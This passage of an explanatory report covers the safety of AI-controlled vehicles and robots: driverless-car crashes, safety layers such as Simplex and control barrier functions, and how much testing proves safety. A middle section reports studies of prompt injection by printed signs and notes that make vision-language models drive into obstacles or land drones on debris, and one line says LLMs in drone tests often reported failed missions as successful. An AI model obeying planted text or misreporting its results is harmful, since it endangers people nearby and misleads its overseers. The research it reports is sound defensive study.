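where v₀ is the starting speed and a is the braking rate. By Waymo's figures, the braking removed at least 17² − 6² = 253 from the square of the speed in mph. A car that began at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her.

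The adjacent school zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, also had a 15 mph limit. The calculation assumes that Waymo's speed figures are correct and that the car would have detected the girl from the same distance. It does not account for a slower car arriving later, when she would have been somewhere else.

By Waymo's account, detection worked well, so this case is poor evidence of a perception failure. It is still unclear whether the car should have treated the street as dangerous before anyone ran into the road. Neither agency has said which component chose the speed or whether that component was built with machine learning.

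### Crashes with a person ready to take over

The cars in the Waymo cases had no driver on board. Avride, a company based in Austin, put a trained operator in the driver's seat, but its cars still crashed. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of crashes in Dallas and Austin. In each crash, the automated system was driving under an operator's supervision. The Dallas Observer reported 16 crashes since the beginning of December. One person reported a minor injury.

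According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), NHTSA cited improper lane changes, poor responses to other vehicles and collisions with stationary objects, such as a large rubbish container. One car hit the door of a parked truck, and another moved into a van while avoiding a truck. The report mentions only one crash in which the operator tried to intervene, though other attempts may not have been recorded.

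An operator has little time to react when a car drifts sideways. If a car passes a parked truck with half a metre to spare and drifts towards it at half a metre per second, it hits the truck after one second. The operator has to notice that the movement is not part of a normal manoeuvre, take the wheel and steer away, which can easily take longer. An operator who has watched the car drive correctly for hours may be even slower.

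Avride says most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users caused many of the situations, according to The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers*. The reports partly support this. In some of the crashes, another driver turned into the Avride car, but others involved a parked truck or a rubbish container and are harder to blame on other road users.

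Avride later issued a recall. Its report, published by NHTSA (2026), refers to 21 incidents between December and April, more than the 16 crashes in the newspaper account. Avride states that in some scenarios its system may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". Learned models make similar confident errors on unfamiliar input, but a conventional planner can also calculate a confidence value, so the phrase does not show which component failed.

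These figures leave out the crashes that operators prevented, so they show only that having an operator present does not make every software error harmless, not that operators are useless.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also relies on a person, the car's ordinary driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare and fog. It opened another in October 2025 into traffic violations, including driving through red lights. Since Tesla favours a single large network, a learned model would probably contribute to such errors. But opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and a supervised car crashes only if the driver also fails to correct it in time.

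### When the fallback fails

Driverless cars usually fall back on stopping, which can create a new problem when many do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

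The cars were programmed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote worker to confirm its decision, and so many did this at once that the requests piled up. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to the congestion.

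Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can handle 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. If a blackout raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes there are 200 unanswered requests, and a new one waits five minutes. Waymo has not published the real numbers, but the example shows how a check that works for one car at a time can fail when many cars need it at once.

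This was a common-cause failure. The cars had separate computers and sensors, but they all faced the same blackout and depended on the same group of people. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some of the cars were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. One car might have to move only so that another can.

Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also announced an update that would let the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests for remote help would make another backlog less likely, but the cars would then make more decisions on their own, including wrong ones. The accounts do not show that a learned model misread anything, and the shortage of remote answers is enough to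 explain much of the delay.

Driverless cars that block a street can also delay emergency services. The Dallas Observer describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. The newspaper does not report how long the ambulance had to wait or whether the delay harmed anyone.

In an earlier accident, the fallback itself injured someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her and stopped on top of her.

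According to the company's recall report, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so the car started moving again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), which added to her injuries.

Pulling over can be sensible after a light side impact, but here it was the worst available choice. The software needed to establish that nobody was under the car before moving, but because it had misclassified the collision, it acted as if it had already done so.

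NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise two weeks later. It also covered another crash with a pedestrian and two reports of Cruise cars driving too close to people on crossings. The agency closed the investigation after Cruise filed its recall on 7 November 2023. By then, California had suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

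After the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car stayed put until a remote worker had called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. This sequence was safer than Cruise's, provided the worker could tell where the girl was. NHTSA is examining this response too. Public accounts of the Cruise accident show that software misclassified the impact, but not whether the error came from a learned model or a conventional rule.

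## Can deceptive signs or instructions make a machine act dangerously?

As far as is known, nobody tried to mislead the driverless cars in those accidents. But a vision-language model (VLM) processes any text its camera records, so someone may be able to influence a machine with a printed sign, without touching its software.

### Why text in the surroundings can act as an instruction

Suppose an operator tells a drone to land on a clear roof, but someone has put up a sign on a debris-covered roof telling it to land there. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. The drone's vision-language model processes the operator's words and the sign together. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a large language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.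 Training can make the model more likely to follow the operator's words, but it can't guarantee this.

Databases once had a similar weakness, because text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. LLMs don't separate the two, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

Deceptive text cannot mislead a conventional controller with fixed inputs. A PID loop for an oven receives a temperature reading, so a sign beside the oven has no effect on it. Someone can still deceive the loop by falsifying the sensor signal, and the MCAS accidents show how much damage a false reading can do. But text can do more than misstate a measurement, because it can give a machine a new destination or an exception to a rule.

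Learned models that choose from a fixed list of answers can also be deceived. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Such a system may report the wrong speed limit, but it cannot interpret a sentence as a new instruction.

### Misleading signs on physical hardware

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs on a small robotic car. A second vehicle blocked the car's path, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs suggested that it was safe to continue. The table shows how often each VLM chose to drive on. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) lists the work for the peer-reviewed 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

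| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the car might hit something but still told it to proceed because of the sign. Like the Waymo car that detected the flood in San Antonio, GPT-4o had the information it needed but made the wrong decision.

These percentages come from photographs taken with the car's camera in different positions and lighting. UC Santa Cruz reports that the signs also overrode the car's navigation as it drove through a university building. For the no-attack comparison, Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test had no harmless sign as a control. But a blank board seems unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 88%.

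They also tested a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one with debris. It always chose the clear roof until a sign marked the roof with debris as safe. With the sign, it chose the roof with debris in 92% of runs.

The attacker in these tests had no access to the models' internals, and adding that access did not make the attacks significantly more successful. But the attacker knew the machine's task and standing instructions, and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Simple signs sometimes failed. In two examples, a driving system based on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on. The success rates may not apply to models newer than GPT-4o.

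### Notes in a robot's workspace

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading notes could change a robot's plan in a sorting task. The researchers photographed a real workspace with 20 different misleading notes, used a harmless note as a control, and asked three vision-language models to plan the robot's next action. The robot arm did not move. The misleading notes produced the attacker's intended result in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. That result was usually a plan to put a piece of fruit in the wrong basket, so the figures measure how often the notes controlled the plan rather than how often the plan was dangerous.

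In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. GPT-4o often resisted only because it did not take the note into account, so a version that recognises text better might lose this protection. A more detailed command from the operator did not help either. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the command stated the whole sorting rule, and 21% when it named only the basket.

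Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. A warning in the prompt was 75 to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a second verification stage was 85 to 100% effective. Software that masked all text in the image stopped every attack, but a robot with this defence can't read labels.

Masking would be even worse for a car. The Waymo cars in Phoenix got into construction zones because they failed to recognise closure signs, and a car that ignored all text would enter such zones more often. Burbano and colleagues raise the same objection, citing road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people works in a household but not on a public street, where no one can know in advance who will need to direct the car.

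A text filter would also miss traps that contain no text, such as objects arranged so that an ordinary movement becomes dangerous. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, on physical robots, with 60 trials per model in each condition. Both models caused hazards more often in these arrangements than in matching harmless ones, where they almost never caused any.

### Corrupted text in a driving model

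A driving model also receives text directly, for example from speech recognition or a navigation system. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in this text change the reasoning and path of two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They kept the camera images the same and introduced errors, such as misspellings, that did not change the intended meaning. They had no access to the models' internals and ran every test on recorded scenes or in simulation.

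The researchers tested up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes, and counted an attack on a scene as successful if any version worked. An attack on the car's path counted only if it increased the average path error by more than one metre. They then ran 50 simulated drives in which the car followed the model's path, with one random corruption of the text at each step.

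| Test | Alpamayo-1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes: reasoning changed | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Recorded scenes: path became worse | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Simulated drives: reasoning changed | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Simulated drives: path became worse | 72% | 48% |

The number of attempts matters for the recorded scenes, because even if each corruption had only a 0.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed in about a third of scenes (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). The simulated drives involved no such search, but small errors could build up from one step to the next. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the error that occurred with clean text, which removes the model's usual error but not random differences between two runs. Chance may therefore explain part of the 72%.

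A worse path did not always lead to a crash. In the simulated drives, successful attacks on Alpamayo-1 added about three or four collisions. In the recorded scenes where a path attack succeeded, the predicted collision rate rose from about 10% to 16% for Alpamayo-1 and from zero to 11% for Alpamayo-1.5.

The models largely ignored malicious instructions in clean text. Alpamayo-1's average path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres with such instructions and 0.93 metres with neutral text. *ReasonBreak* is thus better evidence that the models are sensitive to unfamiliar text than that they follow an attacker's orders, and an ordinary speech-recognition error might have a similar effect. Changes in the models' written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, which fits Manalu and colleagues' finding that this reasoning has limited influence on where the car goes.

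A small conventional program that standardised the text and corrected misspellings against a short word list reduced the rate of changed reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, with almost no added delay. It does not protect against deceptive images or an attacker who adapts to it.

### Five layers of defence for a drone swarm

False numbers can mislead an LLM too. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. Every five seconds, an LLM reads a report of each sensor's waiting data, battery level and signal loss, and decides which sensors the drones should serve. An attacker who falsifies the report can make the LLM neglect the sensors that most need a visit.

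The defence, which is all conventional software, has five layers:

1. **Origin and range:** A cryptographic code shows whether someone altered the report on its way to the LLM, and a second check tests whether the values are physically possible.
2. **Independent predictions:** The software calculates signal loss from the drones' planned positions and battery use from past visits, and compares the results with the report.
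3. **Waiting data:** The amount of data reported must fit what the drones have collected. If a sensor reports 50 packets and a drone collects 24, the next report should be between 26 and 30, because at most four new packets can arrive in that time.
4. **Schedule:** If the LLM's plan neglects a sensor for too long or concentrates visits on a few sensors, the software changes the plan.
5. **Log and fallback:** The software records every decision. After repeated rejections, it switches to a conventional scheduler that does not use the suspect report.

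Homaei and colleagues ran each test 30 times. They measured harm as lost data packets, including failed transmissions. The drones flew fixed routes, so the attack could not make them collide.

| Attack | Active layers | Average packets lost | Time under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 | 0% |
| None | All five | 41 | 0.3% |
| Report altered in transit | None | 125 | 0% |
| Report altered in transit | Layer 1 | 224 | 0% |
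| Report altered in transit | Layer 4 | 93 | 0% |
| Report altered in transit | Layers 1 and 5 | 89 | 93% |
| Reporting software compromised | All five | 90 | 94% |
| Attacker stays within the limits of the checks | All five | 41–43 | about 1–2% |

Layer 1 detected every altered report, yet losses rose by 79%. It replaced each rejected report with the last accepted one, so under a continuous attack the LLM planned with increasingly outdated information. The attacker no longer controlled the schedule, but the mission went worse than with no defence. Layer 4 detected no attacks but reduced the damage by making sure neglected sensors were visited.

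With the fallback, about 58% of the extra packet loss from the attack remained. An attacker who knew the checks and stayed within their limits caused almost no extra loss on average, even with a copy of the LLM to predict its decisions. However, two of the 30 runs with the copy lost about 50 more packets than in the version without it.

The five layers together added 0.13 ms to each five-second cycle. They refused no missions, but the fallback replaced the LLM's plan more than 90% of the time during the stronger attacks. Homaei and colleagues did not run the fallback scheduler through a whole attack-free mission, so it is unclear how much the LLM contributed.

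### How likely is an attack outside the laboratory?

A printed sign is cheap, and one that works on one machine may work on every machine with the same model. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs worked more than half the time on average in images they had not used to design the signs. Robots and drones that use a general-purpose vision-language model to choose their actions from camera images are probably the most exposed, especially if the model is publicly available and an attacker can test signs on it beforehand.

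Attacking a commercial driverless car is harder. An outsider usually doesn't know the software's instructions, and a sign doesn't change what lidar or radar measures, although researchers have deceived lidar by other means. Waymo also uses its vision-language model mainly for rare scenes and checks the planned path separately.

Even ordinary sign recognition has some protection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the system could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments would have a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Consecutive images are similar, so the real chance would be higher. The same memory could help an attacker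 who uses a false sign, because a single wrong detection might stay in memory.

David C advises developers to use conventional safeguards to limit what an LLM can do, because filters cannot catch every possible wording. For the robotic car, an interlock that stopped the motors near an obstacle would have worked regardless of the text on the sign. He adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

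None of these studies reports a real accident caused by deceptive text or images, and no investigator or company has attributed any of the accidents described earlier to such an attack. An attack could still have gone unnoticed, because someone could remove a sign before investigators arrive, and a log without the camera images would contain no record of it.

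## Can a separate safety layer catch the model's errors?

A safety layer between a model and the motors only has to recognise that the proposed action is dangerous, whether the cause is a misleading sign, a hallucination or a missed pedestrian. It doesn't have to recognise the deception itself, as a filter against deceptive text does.

### Hard limits and interlocks

The simplest safety layer applies a fixed rule. If a model outputs a command for a motor speed of 150 RPM and the limit is 100, conventional software reduces the speed to 100 or rejects the command. An interlock also checks the machine's state, such as whether a guard is open.

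Engineers can test such rules thoroughly. An interlock with three on/off signals has only eight combinations, and retraining the model doesn't change the interlock's behaviour. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for keeping the safety system separate from the control system.

Fixed rules work poorly when the line between safe and dangerous keeps changing. A car that brakes for anything within 10 metres would brake too late at 54 km/h and needlessly early at walking pace. The next two designs therefore use the machine's current state to calculate what it may do.

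### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the abilities of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, with a simple, safe controller on standby. A monitor switches control between them.

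The monitor relies on the safe controller's region of attraction, which is the set of states from which that controller is guaranteed to bring the machine back to normal. In each cycle, the following happens:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's state after that command.
3. If the safe controller could still recover from the predicted state, the machine carries out the command.
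4. Otherwise the safe controller takes over until the machine has recovered.

With Simplex, engineers have to verify the safe controller and the monitor, but not the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, since testing beforehand cannot guarantee that a machine will meet only the situations its developers anticipated.

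The guarantee depends on an accurate prediction in step 2. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The researchers repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering commands to see whether the monitor would switch to the safe controller in time. In an idealised simulation, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. The table shows the results on the physical robot for three arrangements of the safe controller on three curves.

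| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 9 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 2 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 |

The calculation used a simplified description of the robot's motion that left out effects such as wheel slip. A longer look-ahead compensated for this, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial rather than proof. Looking further ahead also makes the monitor switch earlier, so the learned controller has less freedom.

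They then let a neural network trained by behaviour cloning drive an urban route three times, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The safe controller stepped in about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. This is encouraging, but they report only three runs, and none without the safety layer for comparison.

### Changing an action as little as possible

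A control barrier function corrects an action instead of handing the machine to another controller. Engineers first define a number h that depends on the machine's state. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safety layer then permits only actions that satisfy the barrier condition:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and h can't fall below zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. This is the central result in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard account of the method.

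Suppose a robot's gripper must stay at least 5 cm from a bottle, and let h be the distance minus 5 cm. With the gripper 15 cm away, h is 10 cm. If α is 2 per second, h may fall by at most 20 cm per second. If the model commands an approach at 30 cm per second, the layer slows it to 20. At a distance of 7 cm, h is 2 cm and the limit is 4 cm per second. The layer leaves commands to move away unchanged.

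Of all the permitted actions, the layer chooses the one closest to the model's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −α·h

where u_model is the action that the model proposed and u is the action that the machine carries out.

This often lets the robot carry on with its task, whereas a Simplex monitor replaces the learned controller completely for a while. Jäger and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. Motors and brakes also have limited strength, so there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

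The method has worked on a fighter jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 with the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. But the pilot was human, so the flights do not show how well the method handles a learned controller's errors.

### Physical robots with and without a layer

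Two studies compared physical robots with and without a safety layer based on barrier functions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a small robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). The arm had to place objects, such as a sugar cube in a cup, while a bottle or box was in its way. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a wheeled robot with three different learned controllers in three places where people were walking.

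| | Robot arm, no layer | Robot arm, layer | Wheeled robot, no layer | Wheeled robot, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 16 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| Runs with a contact or collision | 11 | 3 | 51 | 19 |
| Tasks completed | 13 | 11 | 37 | 62 |
| Runs out of time | – | – | 2 | 9 |

The wheeled robot's collisions with people fell from 29 to 10 in total across the nine combinations of place and controller.

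The layers helped in both studies, and the drawbacks were modest. The arm completed two fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wheeled robot completed more tasks because fewer of its runs ended in a collision, but it ran out of time more often because the layer slowed it in crowded places. The trade-off was clearer in Agarwal's simulations with stationary hazards. The share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

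About one run in five still involved a contact or collision, which would be far too many for a machine that could seriously injure someone. The formal guarantee did not apply in either study, because the arm's layer worked from estimated positions and the wheeled robot's layer was itself a neural network. Yoo and colleagues had trained that network to imitate a barrier function that had access to a simulator's exact data.

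### When the layer receives a wrong distance

A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It can brake at 6 m/s², and its brakes act 0.5 seconds after the safety layer's command. To stop, it needs:

D = v·τ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 26.25 m

where v is the speed, τ the delay and a the braking rate. The layer lets the car keep its speed as long as the nearest obstacle is further away than D.

Now suppose an obstacle is 25 metres away but the perception system reports 40. The car should already be braking, and even if it started now it would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The layer does every calculation correctly, but with the wrong distance. Since 40 is more than 26.25, it approves the model's decision to drive on. If the reported distance stays 15 metres too high, the layer first brakes when the obstacle is really 11.25 metres away. The car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and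 hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h).

Engineers can add a margin for such errors, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops barrier functions that do this. In the example, the layer could subtract 15 metres from every reported distance. It would then brake in time, but the car would have to drive more slowly. With an obstacle correctly reported at 26.25 metres, the highest permitted speed would fall from 15 to 9 m/s. Engineers also need to know the upper limit of the error to set the margin, and the margin does nothing if the perception system misses the obstacle.

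### Sharing the model's perception

A safety layer is most likely to miss an error if it uses the same perception as the model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that its layer keeps a robot's gripper from hitting an obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system has identified the obstacle correctly and captured its whole shape. Waymo's validation layer may have a similar weakness, since at least some of its information appears to come from the model it checks.

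A safety layer can lose much of its benefit if it shares even some of the model's perception errors. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions and the layer misses 1% of these actions. If the layer's errors are independent of the model's, one decision in 100,000 leads to a dangerous movement. If half of the model's errors come from perception errors that the layer shares and therefore never detects, the rate rises to about one in 2,000.

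*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or sensors, because identical components are vulnerable to the same faults. In the braking example, if a radar measured 25 metres and the camera measured 40, the safety layer could use the shorter distance, though doing so would sometimes cause unnecessary braking.

A safety layer that shares the model's information can still be the better choice if separate information arrives too late. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that uses a VLA's internal state to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the model reaches for a glass by mistake, the layer may not treat the glass as an obstacle. But in simulations with moving obstacles, the layer reduced the average collision rate from 76% to 27%. A layer that located the obstacle exactly,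 but only at the start of each run, reduced the rate only to 71%.

Some collisions would remain even with better perception. In one of Agarwal's simulated tests with a moving hazard, the collision rate was 46% without the safety layer and 22% with it. When the layer received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator, the rate was still 18%.

### Hazards that the rules leave out

A safety layer checks only the parts of the machine and its surroundings that its rules cover. Many layers for robot arms protect only the gripper, so the forearm can knock over a glass while the gripper avoids it. Agarwal found that also covering the wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm, reduced collisions with stationary objects from 31% to 25% in simulation.

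The braking check has a similar gap, since it covers obstacles ahead but not a cyclist beside a car changing lanes. Likewise, neither the drone geofence nor SwarmGPT's filter accounted for cranes.

A safety layer can also apply the right rule to the wrong object. Agarwal's layer used a vision-language model (VLM) to identify the object to protect, and in six of 624 simulated runs the VLM picked a plausible but wrong one.

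### Safe steps that add up to danger

Suppose a safety layer only checks whether a car would hit something in the next 0.1 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car covers 1.5 metres in that time. With an obstacle 25 metres ahead, the layer approves 16 of these 0.1-second steps, because none of them causes a collision. The car is then one metre from the obstacle and can no longer stop in time.

Simplex and well-designed barrier functions avoid this by checking whether the machine could still recover after the action. This check is feasible for a car whose braking performance is known, but much harder for a chemical plant, where Alhazmi's validator checked six hours ahead and still failed to prevent three trips.

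### When the fallback is dangerous

When a safety layer rejects an action, the machine needs a different action to take. Stopping is reasonable for many factory machines, but it can cause an accident in traffic. Suppose the layer makes a car brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and another car is following 20 metres behind at 15 m/s. If the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, their car covers 22.5 metres before it starts to slow down, so it hits the first car even if it then brakes just as hard. In the Cruise accident, pulling over was the wrong fallback because a woman was under the car.

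A drone has to keep flying during its fallback, and a wall may be in the way. *FastBridge* (2026) accepts a backup manoeuvre only if its simulated path is safe. In four flights with a physical quadcopter, the safety layer found a valid command in 4,091 of 4,092 control cycles. Designers also have to decide what the drone does when the layer finds no valid command, as happened in the remaining cycle.

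A shutdown can be dangerous in a chemical plant too. If a reaction produces heat, the material already in the vessel keeps reacting for a while after the feed valve closes. A fallback that switched off every pump would stop the cooling while the reaction was still producing heat. The safe response is to stop the feed first and keep the cooling running.

Experimental layers differ in what they do when they find no permitted action. Agarwal's layer lets the arm carry out the model's original command, so it gives no protection in the most difficult situations. The layer by Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop instead, which is safer beside a fixed object but doesn't help if something is moving towards the arm.

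Frequent stops also make a robot less useful. Yoo and colleagues tested an older method, NeRF-CBF, which stops the robot if none of the actions it tries is acceptable. In a simulated lobby, the robot ran out of time in 50 to 68% of runs, depending on which learned controller it used.

### A person as the safety layer

A person can recognise a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for. A driver who looks through the windscreen also doesn't depend on the car's cameras, so the driver and the car are less likely to make the same mistake. The main difficulty is that the person may not have enough time to react.

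In the braking example, the automatic system needs 0.5 seconds to react, and the stopping distance is 26.25 metres. If a driver has to take over instead, the distance grows to 48.75 metres with a two-second takeover and 93.75 metres with a five-second one. These takeover times are only illustrations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that real ones depend strongly on the conditions.

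Much of the research uses driving simulators, and most of it reports averages, which can hide the dangerous cases. If drivers take two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and have three seconds to avoid it, a driver who needs four still crashes.

A quick takeover isn't necessarily safe either. A driver may grab the wheel within a second and steer into the next lane without noticing the car there. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, describes how takeover time relates to the time available and the outcome, but only qualitatively, so designers can't use it to calculate how much warning a driver needs.

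The Avride crashes and the remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus don't show how often human supervisors fail, because those accounts leave out the errors that supervisors caught.

People also can't replace a fast automatic layer. Agarwal's layer corrected about a quarter of the arm's commands at a target rate of 20 per second, or about five corrections a second, far more than a person could make. Human approval is more realistic for slow decisions, such as whether to load a new PLC program or change a setpoint.

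Even with enough time, a supervisor needs a source of information besides the model, because the LLMs in the drone tests often reported failed missions as successful.

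## How much evidence would show that such a machine is safe enough?

Yoo and colleagues tested their wheeled robot's safety layer in 90 runs, which was enough to show that the layer prevents many collisions but not that it prevents rare accidents. A robot that seriously injures someone once in 10,000 runs on average would have a 99% chance of completing 90 runs without doing so.

### The zero-accident rule

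A short calculation gives the amount of testing that a rare accident requires. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate r, for example per mile or per hour. The probability of no accident during an exposure of n miles or hours is then:

P(no accident) = e^(−r·n)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be so long that a machine with rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing it without an accident:

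e^(−r·n) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That figure comes from the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), which used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the report that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

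If a factory machine may fail dangerously at most once in ten million hours, the rule requires 30 million hours of operation. One machine running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and 1,000 identical machines would need about 3.4 years.

A single accident raises the required distance from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 435 million miles for the fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take 5 billion miles, but criticises RAND's statistical method as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

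*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that it takes far fewer miles to test safety using more frequent events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 0.8 million miles without one would be enough to show that a vehicle does at least as well. Most comparisons therefore use injuries or airbag deployments. But few minor crashes do not guarantee few deaths, because different situations may cause fatal crashes.

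### Why a software update weakens earlier evidence

The rule assumes that every mile tests the same machine. A safety researcher in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls this assumption "invariance of everything". An update violates that assumption, especially if engineers retrain a model. The old miles are still some evidence of safety, because most of the behaviour probably stays the same, but nobody can say exactly how much weight to give them.

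The same researcher prefers to ask how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from the design and earlier tests. This is more realistic than assuming they had none, but the answer depends on how good the earlier evidence was.

Waymo's fleet covered roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about four million a week. If the mileage count restarted after an update, the fleet would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles. A large rise in injuries would show up much sooner. The fleet now has about three injury crashes a week, and would have 15 at the human rate. But injury counts would not have revealed the problem with the software release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, because Waymo knew of no collisions linked to it.

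### The best record of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes in the human benchmark to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

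The methods come from peer-reviewed studies led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano. The latest study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

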